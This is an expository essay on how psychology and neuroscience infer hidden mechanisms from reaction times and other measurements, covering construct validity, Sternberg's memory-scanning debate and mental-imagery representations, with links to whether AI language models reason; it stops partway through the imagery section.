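# Inferring hidden mechanisms from measurements in psychology and neuroscience, and the question of whether AI systems reason

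## Measurements, phenomena and hidden mechanisms

Psychologists and neuroscientists study processes that nobody can watch directly. To find out how people remember, decide or reason, a psychologist can time their answers, count their mistakes and ask them what they were thinking, and a neuroscientist can also record electrical signals or blood flow in the brain. Theories in both fields are about the mechanism, meaning the parts, operations and organisation inside a system that produce what it does. Different mechanisms can produce the same answer times and mistakes, so a theory that fits the measurements well often leaves open which mechanism is at work. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether AI systems reason, where the measurements are mostly test scores and written answers and the open question is what kind of process produces them.

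### From one reaction time to a mechanism

Suppose a volunteer sits in front of eight lamps, each with its own key. One lamp lights up, and 640 milliseconds later the volunteer presses the matching key. A psychologist can learn almost nothing from that one time. Part of the delay comes from choosing among eight keys and part from a blink, a stiff key or a wandering thought, so the next trial may well take 580 milliseconds. Over several hundred trials, this variation mostly averages out. If the psychologist then repeats the experiment with four lamps and with two, each doubling of the number of lamps adds about the same amount to the average time. Psychologists call this pattern Hick's law and have found it with many kinds of signals and responses.

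In *Saving the Phenomena*, the philosophers of science Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguished data from phenomena. Data are the records an experiment leaves behind, such as reaction times, error rates or photographs from a particle detector. Phenomena are stable, repeatable features of the world that researchers detect through those records. In these terms, the 640 milliseconds is a datum and Hick's law is a phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward argued that scientific theories explain phenomena but generally not data.

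Their example is the melting point of lead, which reference books list as 327 degrees Celsius. In one standard method, a technician packs powdered lead into a thin tube, fixes a sensor to the outside and notes the temperature when the tube changes colour. There is always a small gap between the sensor and the lead, and the technician never reacts at exactly the right moment, so repeated readings vary. If the small errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower a reading, the mean of the readings is a good estimate of the true value, and their spread gives the likely error. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but not why a particular reading was 326.8, because that reading also depended on the sensor, the tube and the technician.

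A phenomenon should also turn up under more than one procedure. If it appears only in one very specialised body of data, researchers have reason to suspect an artefact of the equipment or the analysis. They can also disagree about which phenomenon they have found. Bogen and Woodward describe two studies of patients with damage to the brain's frontal lobes. Brenda Milner took her patients' test scores as a sign that they had trouble giving up a failed strategy, while Hans-Lukas Teuber took his patients' scores as a sign of poor coordination between movement and the senses.

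*Making contact with observations* disputes the view that theories leave data unexplained. It argues, with the melting point of lead as one example, that theories do predict data once researchers add auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions about instruments and circumstances that any test needs. The objection seems logically right, but in psychology the auxiliary hypotheses are often weaker than the theory itself. Predicting a single reaction time would require a theory of attention, fatigue and finger muscles, and if the prediction failed, nobody would know which part was wrong.

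Inferring the mechanism from the phenomenon is harder still. Each doubling of the number of lamps adds the same amount of time, and more than one mechanism could explain this. The volunteer may rule out half of the lamps, then half of the rest, until one remains, so that two lamps take one step, four take two and eight take three. Or the volunteer's brain may weigh all the lamps at once. Noisy evidence for each lamp builds up, and the volunteer responds when the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. With more lamps, a wrong one is more likely to reach the threshold by chance, so a volunteer who wants to keep errors rare has to set the threshold higher and wait longer. This extra wait is also roughly constant for each doubling, so the two mechanisms produce much the same average times.

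This is called mimicry, when two different mechanisms predict the same measurements. Physicists face it too. Bogen and Woodward recount how physicists at CERN took about 290,000 photographs in search of one kind of particle interaction and counted roughly 100 as evidence for it, after taking care to exclude other interactions that leave similar tracks. Collecting more data of the same kind can resolve mimicry only if the mechanism is identifiable from that kind of data, meaning that an unlimited amount of it could single out the mechanism among its rivals. To the extent that the two curves for the lamps coincide, a million more average times would not help, but a different kind of data might, such as the full spread of the times or the pattern of errors.

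### Names for patterns and claims about what exists

A psychologist who has found Hick's law might name the quantity that rises with each doubling of the number of options "choice load", and might then easily start talking about choice load as something inside the volunteer. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) wrote the standard warning about this. They separated intervening variables, which only summarise relations among observable things, from hypothetical constructs, which refer to an entity or process that nobody has observed.

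Their comparison came from electricity. Giving the resistance of a wire means saying only how much current a given voltage will produce. An electron, however, is supposed to be a thing. Physicists support their statements about electrons with measurements, but those statements mean more than a summary of the measurements would.

MacCorquodale and Meehl's main example in psychology was "habit strength", a quantity in Clark Hull's learning theory. Hull computed it by multiplying together terms for the number of rewarded trials, the delay before the reward, the size of the reward, and the time between the signal and the animal's response. The term for the number of rewarded trials, $N$, is $1 - e^{-iN}$, which starts at zero and levels off towards one, with the constant $i$ setting the speed of learning. MacCorquodale and Meehl named this term "cumulative reinforcement" and argued that saying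 it exists could only mean that the equation fits. They also pointed out that Hull's terms can be grouped into fifteen equivalent sets of named variables without changing any prediction. But if someone adds that habit strength is a change in nervous tissue, the theory could be false even if the equation fits every experiment perfectly.

A physicist can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature from the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny colliding particles, plus some simplifying assumptions. But nobody can derive the existence of the particles from that law. Observed laws are therefore necessary for the truth of a hypothetical construct but never sufficient, which is why mimicry is possible.

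An older dispute between instrumentalists and realists lies behind this. Instrumentalists hold that theoretical terms are tools for organising and predicting observations, and can be useful fictions. Realists hold that these terms are meant to refer to real things, and that a theory is wrong if those things don't exist. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* traces the idea of useful fictions in psychology to the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger. The instrumentalist view has some merit. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner kept almost entirely to intervening variables, so no discovery about the brain could contradict his theory, but this also left him with no account of how the brain produces behaviour.

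MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted both kinds of concept but objected to switching between them without notice. They criticized the use of Freud's libido, which psychoanalysts introduced as a general name for sexual needs and later described as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety. This gave libido the properties of a fluid, though the nervous system has no pipes to carry one. They proposed that a hypothetical construct should at least be compatible with what is known in the neighbouring, more basic science. They admitted that judging this takes some guessing about future discoveries, since neurology might yet find a process with the right formal properties.

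It is just as easy to move from scores to mechanisms without noticing when using the word "reasoning". A sentence such as "this model reasons well" can simply mean that the model scores highly on a set of tests, in which case the scores are enough to show whether it is true. It can also be a claim about the process inside the model, for which the scores are only part of the evidence.

### Three accounts of a valid test

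In psychology, a construct is an unobserved attribute or process, such as working memory or reasoning, that a theory posits and a test is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the construct. There are three main accounts of what construct validity requires.

In the oldest account, from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts. In the paper's invented example, a questionnaire X might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect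 linear relation and 0 is none.) That correlation alone could mean that X measures academic ambition. But X also correlates .45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how badly people think under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career goals. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

On this account validity comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on it. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a creativity test that correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory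 problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that does reflect creativity is 36 per cent, so that share would lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

Psychology's networks are loose, as Cronbach and Meehl said themselves. Psychologists will know what anxiety is when they know all the laws that involve it, and they don't. More than one construct can fit the same position in a loose web of correlations. A failed prediction is also hard to interpret because each check of the network tests the measure and the theory together, as Strauss and Smith (2009) point out in *Construct Validity*. The philosopher Freiesleben (2026) defends the network account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, but takes seriously the deeper objection that a position in a web of laws can give a word its meaning but can't guarantee that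 the word refers to anything.

Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane shifted the focus of validation from the construct to the argument that people build on a score. Suppose a school uses a reading test to decide which pupils get extra lessons. The school is assuming that the marking was accurate, that pupils would score about the same on other passages, that scores reflect reading outside the test, and that low-scoring pupils will benefit from the lessons. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and validation means examining the whole argument. The official position in American testing is close to this. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the joint standards of the main professional bodies, which define validity as the degree of support for interpreting scores for a proposed use. Shepard defends combining interpretation and use in one concept.

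Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, considers that union a mistake, because what a score means and whether people should use it are incompatible concerns. The reading test supports this objection. If the extra lessons turn out to be useless, the school should stop sending pupils to them, but that would not show that the test measures reading badly. Freiesleben raises a further difficulty for questions about mechanisms, which is that an account focused on what people infer from a score explains little about what the construct is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need to rest on a network of the older kind.

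*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other tests are no longer part of the definition. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the score, for example how being anxious leads a person to tick a certain box.

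This is the realist position applied to testing, and it is demanding because often the only reason to believe in the attribute is the pattern of scores it is supposed to explain. Freiesleben raises this problem for AI, where it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He notes that the status of constructs is controversial even for people, and therefore prefers the network account for AI tests. He replies to Borsboom that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so a test that doesn't fit the network is suspect on either view.

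That reply is fair, but it makes the correlations only a necessary condition. To say that a particular hidden process produced a score is to make a causal claim, which requires causal evidence. Even a test that meets both of Borsboom's conditions can leave the mechanism unknown. For example, people measured temperature with thermometers long before physicists could explain heat by the motion of molecules.

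### Levels, interventions and abilities

*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) explains what would count as knowing the mechanism, using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level is what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and the form in which it represents information. The implementation level is the hardware. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, which is why the order of the items doesn't change the bill. At the algorithmic level, it might add digits column by column and carry. At the implementation level, it might use cogwheels or a chip.

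For van Bree, the computational level describes what needs explaining, and a mechanism consists of the other two levels together. Neither a list of neurons nor a computer program that nobody has connected to neurons is therefore a mechanism. The program must also be the one the brain uses, since a program that could produce the behaviour is only a candidate. Two systems can match at two levels and differ at the third. For example, computer memory and DNA both store information for later retrieval, as strings of symbols that other parts of the system read out, but the symbols are transistor states in one and chemical bases in the other.

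Prediction is a poor guide to mechanism. Anyone can predict a car's speed from the speedometer's pointer, but the pointer doesn't drive the car. Researchers usually address this problem by intervening, which means changing part of the system and observing the effect. Cutting off the fuel slows the car, whereas bending the pointer doesn't affect its speed. Interventions also have limits. If a brain region stops working and a person can no longer understand grammar, that is good evidence that the region matters for grammar. But van Bree counts this as a stage before finding the mechanism, because it narrows down where to look but doesn't explain how the parts do the job.

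Damage can also produce dissociations, in which an injury or manipulation impairs one task but spares another. Cronbach and Meehl mention patients who did worse on a maze test after brain operations but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. In a double dissociation, a second case shows the reverse, which here would be a patient with poor verbal scores and a normal maze score. Researchers can also use brain imaging to infer in the opposite direction, from activity in a region to a mental process. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. An example is concluding that somebody felt fear because a region that is often active during fear was active.

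The distinction between competence and performance matters for every test of a person or a machine. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is the behaviour on a particular task, which other factors can raise or lower. Cronbach and Meehl describe a mathematics test on which many students make mistakes because they misread the questions, so their low scores are weak evidence about their mathematical ability. A high score is also weak evidence if the student has seen the answers beforehand. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the distinction to AI and caution that a failure may come from the wording of a question or the method of evaluation.

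A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the strengths of billions of connections between the units, known as weights. When somebody types a question, the model turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of units. The values that the units take are the model's internal activations, and the model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The effects of training can be seen in the model's behaviour. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A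 reasoning model is a language model with further training to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A chain of thought reads like a person's account of how they solved a problem, but it may not be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. The companies behind many leading models don't release the weights, so outsiders can often study only behaviour. Researchers who have the weights can record every activation and overwrite any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. For example, they can copy activations from one run of the model into another.

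## Whether memory search checks items one at a time

The oldest way to time a hidden mental step is to measure two tasks that differ only in that step and subtract one time from the other. According to *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a textbook chapter, Hermann von Helmholtz introduced this subtraction method in 1850, when he found that nerve signals travel at about 30 metres per second. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied it to mental operations in the 1860s. In one of his experiments, volunteers took about 67 milliseconds longer to respond to a touch when they also had to tell whether it was on the left or the right. Donders treated the difference as the time the extra mental step took. For telling a red light from a white one, the difference was 154 milliseconds.

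Crump Lab's *Information Processing*, an open textbook chapter, compares mental stages to a crayon assembly line that heats the wax, colours it, pours it and shapes it. A manager could time the colouring by comparing how long the line takes with and without it, provided the other steps took equally long both times. Donders similarly had to assume that a mental stage can be added without changing the others. This is often doubtful. A volunteer who knows that only one response is possible can get the hand ready before the signal comes. With two possible responses, the volunteer can't prepare as well, so the extra time is partly due to poorer preparation and not only to the choice. Brain-imaging researchers later adopted the subtraction method, which relies on the same assumption.

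### Sternberg's straight line

Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, avoided this problem in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966) by keeping the task the same and changing only the number of items to remember. He showed students a series of one to six digits, each for 1.2 seconds. About two seconds after the last one, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it hadn't, then tried to recall the series in order.

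Eight students did 144 trials each, with rewards for being fast and making few mistakes. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials. Their mean reaction time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit, from a base of about 397 milliseconds, and a straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the means. In another experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits for 180 trials in a row. Reaction time rose by 38.3 milliseconds per digit, so practice with a particular set seemed to make little difference to the slope.

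Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another, at about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The 397 milliseconds would then cover everything else, such as seeing the test digit and moving the arm. At about 26 digits per second, the scan is roughly four times as fast as people can silently pronounce digit names. He therefore thought the scan was separate from the silent rehearsal his students reported.

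He also inferred that the scan is exhaustive, meaning that it continues to the end of the list even after finding a match. If people stopped at the match, they would need on average $(n+1)/2$ comparisons for a "yes" on a list of $n$ digits, but $n$ comparisons for a "no", so the line for "yes" should be half as steep. If the "no" slope was 38 milliseconds per digit, the two slopes should then differ by 19. In the first experiment they differed by 9.6 milliseconds, but mainly because "yes" answers to one-digit lists were unusually fast. For lists of two to six digits the difference was 3.1 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.2, and in the second experiment it was 1.6.

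Sternberg suggested that an exhaustive scan, though it seems wasteful, might be efficient if finding out whether a match has occurred is slow and has to interrupt the scan. Finding out once at the end would then be quicker than doing so after each item.

### How a parallel search produces the same line

Let $m$ be the mean time for one comparison. A serial scan of all $n$ digits then takes $nm$ on average.

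Now suppose that the comparisons all start at once but share a fixed capacity $v$, measured in comparisons per millisecond. While $k$ digits are unfinished, each gets $v/k$. Suppose also that a comparison is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has been running, so its duration follows an exponential distribution. Each of the $k$ comparisons finishes at rate $v/k$, so the total rate is $k \times v/k = v$, and the average wait for the next completion is $1/v$. The remaining $k-1$ comparisons then get $v/(k-1)$ each, so the total rate is still $v$ and the next wait also averages $1/v$. A list of $n$ digits involves $n$ such waits and takes $n/v$ on average. The total time therefore increases linearly with $n$, as it does when the comparisons happen one at a time, and the two lines are identical if $1/v$ equals $m$.

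If the serial comparisons also take exponentially distributed times, both totals are sums of $n$ random waits of the same kind, so the two models give the same distribution of reaction times, as well as the same average. A psychologist then cannot identify the mechanism from reaction times on this task, however many trials they run.

Things are different if the comparisons run in parallel without sharing anything, each at its own rate $u$. With $n$ of them running, the first one finishes after $1/(nu)$ on average, the next one $1/((n-1)u)$ later, and so on until the last one, which takes another $1/u$. The total is

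$$\frac{1}{u}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With 38 milliseconds for $m$, $1/v$ and $1/u$, the average search times in milliseconds are:

| Digits in the list | Serial scan | Parallel search, shared capacity | Parallel search, no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 3 | 114 | 114 | 70 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 5 | 190 | 190 | 87 |
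| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

Slower comparisons would make the numbers in the last column rise more steeply, but the rise would still follow a curve. To get the full rise of 190 milliseconds between one digit and six, $1/u$ would have to be about 131 milliseconds. The second digit would then add 66 milliseconds and the sixth only 22.

Sternberg tested this possibility in two ways. He compared his averages with a logarithmic curve, which is close to the curve for unshared parallel search, and they deviated from it significantly in both experiments. His line also rose faster than a general upper limit on how fast the total time can grow when the comparison times are independent of each other. He therefore ruled out a class of mechanisms that seems to exist elsewhere in the mind. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Parallel Visual Processing in Human Vision* (2016), people who looked for a specific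 target in a visual scene had reaction times that rose logarithmically with the number of items.

But he hadn't ruled out a parallel search with shared capacity. The mathematical psychologist James Townsend worked on this problem for decades. His *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (1971) examined how far data can distinguish the two kinds of process. By 1990 several researchers had published parallel models that predict straight lines, and Townsend's *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990) concluded that a rising line mainly shows that capacity is limited, meaning that the whole search takes longer when there are more items. The limit could come from a serial scan, a parallel search with too little capacity, or some mixture. A flat line is more informative, because a serial scan of the whole list could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in proportion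 to the length of the list, which is hard to believe.

Many psychologists knew this and continued to write "serial", often because they thought it was the simpler explanation. Townsend warned that people soon accept an uncontested convention as fact, and drop the "as if" from "as if serial". He also wasn't convinced that the serial explanation was simpler. In some search tasks, practice makes the line almost flat. It seems simpler to suppose that a parallel search has gained capacity than that a serial search has become parallel.

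### Slowing one comparison at a time

Sternberg had meanwhile found another way to use reaction times, the additive-factor method, published in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). Donders had needed to add or remove a whole stage, but this method only requires the researcher to change how long a stage takes. Suppose that printing the test digit faintly adds 50 milliseconds, and that making the list two digits longer adds 76. If people first identify the test digit and then search the list, and if each change slows only one of these stages, both changes together should add 126 milliseconds. If they add clearly more or less than that, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

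Additive results are harder to interpret than they look, which led to a dispute over an experiment in which people named the colour of a printed word. They were slower when the colour was pale and when the word named a different colour, and the two effects added up. Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, used computer models to argue that a single process affected by both factors could explain this. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that their simulation wasn't additive. If it had been, the delay from a conflicting word, compared with a neutral one, would have been the same at every strength of colour. Instead, the delay was 1.77 for the palest colour, fell to 1.00 and rose again to 1.47, in arbitrary units.

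Still, Sternberg agreed that additive effects are evidence for separate stages but don't prove them. Other models also produce additive effects on average reaction time, such as one where processes overlap in time and pass along partial results. In all the models of this kind that he knew of, the processes are distinct and each factor affects only one of them. Additive effects are therefore better evidence for two distinct processes than for one finishing before the other starts.

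Townsend and others developed the method into a test of serial against parallel search. The list stays the same length throughout, so the test doesn't depend on how the time grows with the number of items. Suppose there are two memorised items, and the researcher can make the comparison with either one fast (40 milliseconds) or slow (70 milliseconds) without affecting the other. The search times are then:

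| | Serial, both must finish | Parallel, both must finish | Parallel, first to finish decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| One slow, one fast | 110 | 70 | 40 |
| Both slow | 140 | 70 | 70 |

In the serial search, each slow comparison adds 30 milliseconds whether or not the other is slow, so the effects are additive. When both comparisons run in parallel and both must finish, one slow comparison adds 30 milliseconds and slowing the other as well adds nothing more, so the effects are subadditive. In a parallel search that ends when the first comparison finishes, one slow comparison adds nothing and two add 30 milliseconds, so the effects are superadditive. Real comparison times vary from trial to trial, but Townsend proved that the direction of the effect stays the same for broad classes of models.

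Researchers later extended the test from averages to the whole distribution of reaction times. At each moment $t$, they take the share $S(t)$ of trials on which the volunteer hasn't answered yet, and combine the four conditions:

$$C(t) = S_{\text{slow, slow}}(t) - S_{\text{slow, fast}}(t) - S_{\text{fast, slow}}(t) + S_{\text{fast, fast}}(t).$$

With the serial times in the table, only the trials with two fast comparisons have finished after 100 milliseconds, so $C$ is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. After 125 milliseconds, only the trials with two slow comparisons are still running, so $C$ is $+1$. The curve therefore dips below zero and then rises above it by the same amount. With the parallel times for a search in which both comparisons must finish, $C$ is $-1$ between 40 and 70 milliseconds and zero otherwise. This test improves on the test of averages because a serial scan should produce a distinctive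 curve. In the test of averages, a serial scan should produce no interaction, but an experiment with too few trials can easily miss an interaction that exists.

All of this depends on selective influence, the assumption that each change slows only the comparison it is meant to slow. Researchers can check it in part. Slowing a comparison should leave more trials unfinished at every moment, so if the curves for the fast and slow conditions cross, something else has probably changed. But the assumption can be wrong even if the curves don't cross. Suppose people scan serially but hurry when both comparisons are slow, and save 10 milliseconds. The total for two slow comparisons is then 130 milliseconds instead of 140, and the effects look subadditive, as in a parallel search. Sternberg maintained that an additive result needs no separate proof of selective influence, because it supports both the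 stages and selective influence. That seems right, but it doesn't help with a subadditive result, which a failure of selective influence could explain.

The parallel search with shared capacity also violates selective influence. When one comparison finishes, the other speeds up, so anything that slows the first also delays the second. The search runs at full capacity $v$ throughout, so its total time is the total work divided by $v$, as in a serial scan with the same capacity. It predicts additive effects and the same dip and rise in the distribution as the serial scan. The factorial tests can therefore distinguish a serial scan from a parallel search only if finished comparisons don't free capacity for the others.

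Interrupting the search might distinguish serial from parallel search. A serial search would leave at most one item partly checked, while a parallel search could leave several. Townsend describes a method, tried in a pilot experiment, in which people give a second response for each item after their first. The accuracy of the second responses should follow a different pattern if several items were partly checked than if at most one was. The results were compatible with the most lenient version of the serial hypothesis but harder to reconcile with stricter versions. The method can't rule out a system that switches rapidly back and forth between items.

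### Averages and individuals

Nobody seems to have applied the factorial test to Sternberg's memory task until the early 2000s, when Townsend and a colleague tried it with five volunteers in Belgrade. The volunteers memorised two invented words, such as MAL and NAM, and then saw a test word. People take longer to reject a memorised word that sounds like the test word, so the experimenters could slow either comparison by choosing a similar-sounding word for that position. They analysed the trials where the right answer was "no", because people have to check both words to reach it.

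One volunteer's results looked serial throughout and another's looked parallel throughout. The other three volunteers' results looked serial when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the list, and parallel when it came after 2 seconds. So with a gap of 2 seconds, about as long as in Sternberg's original experiment, four of the five looked parallel. But the averages of all five were additive, so a psychologist who saw only those would have concluded that people search serially. The experiment had only five volunteers, and Sternberg later objected that it didn't meet all his conditions for a fair test, partly because the lists were so short. Still, it shows that an average can suggest a mechanism that many of the people included in it don't use.

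*Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (Corbin and Marquer, 2009) found a similar gap among 72 psychology students in Paris. Half of them had to recall the digits after each answer, as in the original experiment. In both groups the averages replicated the 1966 results. A straight line explained about 98 per cent of the variance, and the slopes for "yes" and "no" were nearly equal. But individual slopes ranged from 6 to 139 milliseconds per digit, and only nine of the 72 students showed both of Sternberg's findings.

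Corbin and Marquer also asked the students how they did the task. Most often, students said they compared the test digit with the list immediately, without going back over the list. Others said they went through it until they found a match. Only five reported going through the whole list whenever it was long enough to need it. All five were in the group that had to recall the digits, where going through to the end helped them keep the list in mind. These reports are weak evidence about the scan, because people probably can't observe it if it runs at 26 digits per second. They may instead be describing the slower rehearsal that Sternberg had already distinguished from the scan.

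Some of the variation between the students must also have been noise, since each contributed only about a dozen trials for each combination of list length and answer. In *When Group Means Fail*, Grandy, Lindenberger and Werkle-Bergner (2017) collected more data per person, having 32 adults each do 1,488 trials over eight sessions. In the first session, the group averages fitted the serial exhaustive scan, but the individual data were too unreliable to show who was using it. By the last three sessions, the differences between people were reliable, but the group averages no longer fitted the scan well, and it described only 13 of the 32 people. Practice may have changed how some of them searched, so these results don't show how many were scanning serially at the start. Grandy and colleagues doubt that a single session can show whether any particular person scans serially.

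### Recognition without a scan

Serial and parallel searches both compare the test digit with each memorised digit and record the outcome. *Short-Term Memory Scanning Viewed as Exemplar-Based Categorization* (Nosofsky, Little and colleagues, 2011) applies a different model to Sternberg's task, in which the test item activates every memorised item at once and no separate outcomes are recorded. A memorised item is activated more strongly if it is similar to the test item and the memory of it is strong. The decision depends on the total activation, $A$, and a fixed background level, $B$. It is a random walk, a count that moves one step at a time, towards "yes" with probability $A/(A+B)$ and otherwise towards "no". The person responds when the count reaches a threshold on either side.

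On a longer list, many of the items are older and have weaker traces, so a matching item tends to produce less activation. If both thresholds are three steps away, the walk takes 4.8 steps on average when $A$ is four times $B$, and 5.6 when $A$ is three times $B$. A "no" also gets slower, because each extra item adds a little similarity to $A$ and so weakens the count's drift towards "no". Reaction times therefore rise with the length of the list, although the model does not check items one at a time. Nosofsky and colleagues report that the model accounts for a wide range of results, including individuals' reaction time distributions and the mistakes people make with easily confused colours. Donkin and Nosofsky (2012) wrote in *The structure of short-term memory scanning* that there was still no consensus on whether the search is serial, parallel or based on this kind of global access.

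In 2016, fifty years after his first paper, Sternberg defended the serial exhaustive scan. He argued that many of the findings against it came from tasks that resemble his but produce different patterns of reaction times. For example, some experimenters had shown the whole list at once, presented the test item very soon after the list, or used each "no" item only once, which let people reject whatever looked unfamiliar. He also thought that many volunteers had too little reason to be fast and accurate. The Paris study gives his argument some support. Among the students who had to recall the list, the average slope was above 55 milliseconds for each of the reported ways of searching, compared with Sternberg's 38, so these students may have been doing a somewhat different task.

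Sternberg also had evidence against theories in which people judge how familiar the test item is. If familiarity carries over from earlier trials, "no" digits should be harder to reject when there are only a few of them, because each one comes up more often. In his experiments, the number of "no" digits made no difference. In another experiment, 12 people searched either a list they were holding in mind or, while remembering a string of letters, a list they had learned earlier. The slope was 32.5 milliseconds per item for the active list and 62.6 for the learned one, nearly double. Sternberg thought a familiarity theory with plausible settings was unlikely to produce such a large change. A parallel search with shared capacity could easily produce it, though, because its slope is $1/v$, which doubles if remembering the letters takes up half of the capacity.

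## Whether mental images are pictures or descriptions

Reaction times that rise in a straight line also started a long dispute about mental images. Most people say they can picture a friend's face or their own kitchen, and hardly any psychologist now doubts that they have such experiences. The dispute is about the representation behind the experience, the form in which the mind holds the information while a person uses it, which might be more like a picture or more like a written description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* warns that writers often confuse the experience with the inner picture that may or may not cause it, a confusion the word "image" encourages.

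### Turning and scanning an image

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into a rigid arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object in different orientations, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image, which no rotation could make match. The volunteers pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". Mirror images have the same parts and bends, so the volunteers could not find the answer by looking for a feature that only one of the objects had.

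The two views of the same object differed by an angle of between 0 and 180 degrees, in steps of 20. Reaction times rose linearly with the angle, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180, depending on the volunteer. From the slope, Shepard and Metzler calculated an average speed of roughly 60 degrees per second. All eight volunteers said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could turn it no faster than a certain speed.

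For some pairs, the experimenters had rotated one drawing flat on the page. For others, they had rotated the object in depth, which changes the drawing itself because some faces of the cubes come into view and others disappear. The volunteers took no longer for rotations in depth. If they had been mentally rotating the flat drawing, those rotations should have taken longer, so they were probably using some representation of the solid object.

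Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) describe similar results for scanning. Volunteers learned to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, such as a hut and a tree, with each pair a different distance apart. They then imagined the map, focused on one object, heard the name of another, and pressed a button when they reached it in their image. The greater the distance on the map, the longer they took. Distance made no difference in a control group, who also imagined the map and focused on an object but only had to decide whether the named object was on the island, which they could do without consulting the image.

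In an earlier scanning experiment, longer distances also had more items along the way, so people might have been passing through a chain of stored facts, one per item. Kosslyn's group therefore varied the distance and the number of letters in between separately, and found that each added time on its own.

### An array or a set of statements

Kosslyn and colleagues compared a mental image to the picture that a computer draws on a screen from stored data. On their theory, the image is a grid of cells, called an array, in which each part represents a part of the object and distances represent distances on the object. The back of an imagined car, for example, represents the back of the car. Phrases work differently, since "my" is part of the phrase "my car" but doesn't represent a part of the car. The theory holds that scanning farther across an image takes longer because there is more of the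 array to cross, and that turning an image farther takes longer because it passes through the orientations in between.

The rival theory is that people store the same information as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the hut is three centimetres north of the tree". Propositions aren't sentences in English or any other language, and on this theory people would use the same format for what they see and what they read. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, sketched how this could work for a letter R. The description lists the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them, and the direction of each important point from the letter's axis. To rotate the letter, the system changes those directions by a few degrees at a time, so a larger rotation takes longer.

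Defenders of the picture theory objected that a half turn should be especially easy for a system that uses descriptions, because it only has to swap left with right and up with down. But people take longer to rotate an image by 180 degrees than by 45. Anderson replied that a computer can also rotate a picture-like array by 180 degrees in one calculation. Neither format implies that rotation happens in small steps, so both theories have to assume it.

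### How one format can copy the other

Anderson generalised this reply. His premise was that a representation predicts nothing by itself. A theory also needs a process $E$ that encodes a stimulus $S$ into the representation, a process $T$ that transforms it, for example by rotating it, and a process $D$ that produces a response. Experiments therefore always test a representation together with the processes that work on it. He added that researchers with only behavioural data can observe the stimuli, the responses and the times between them, but not $E$, $T$ or $D$.

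Suppose that a one-to-one mapping $f$ gives each state in one format its own counterpart in another, and that a computation can recover the original state from its counterpart. Anderson thought this held for pictures and propositions, because a complete enough description can include everything in a picture.

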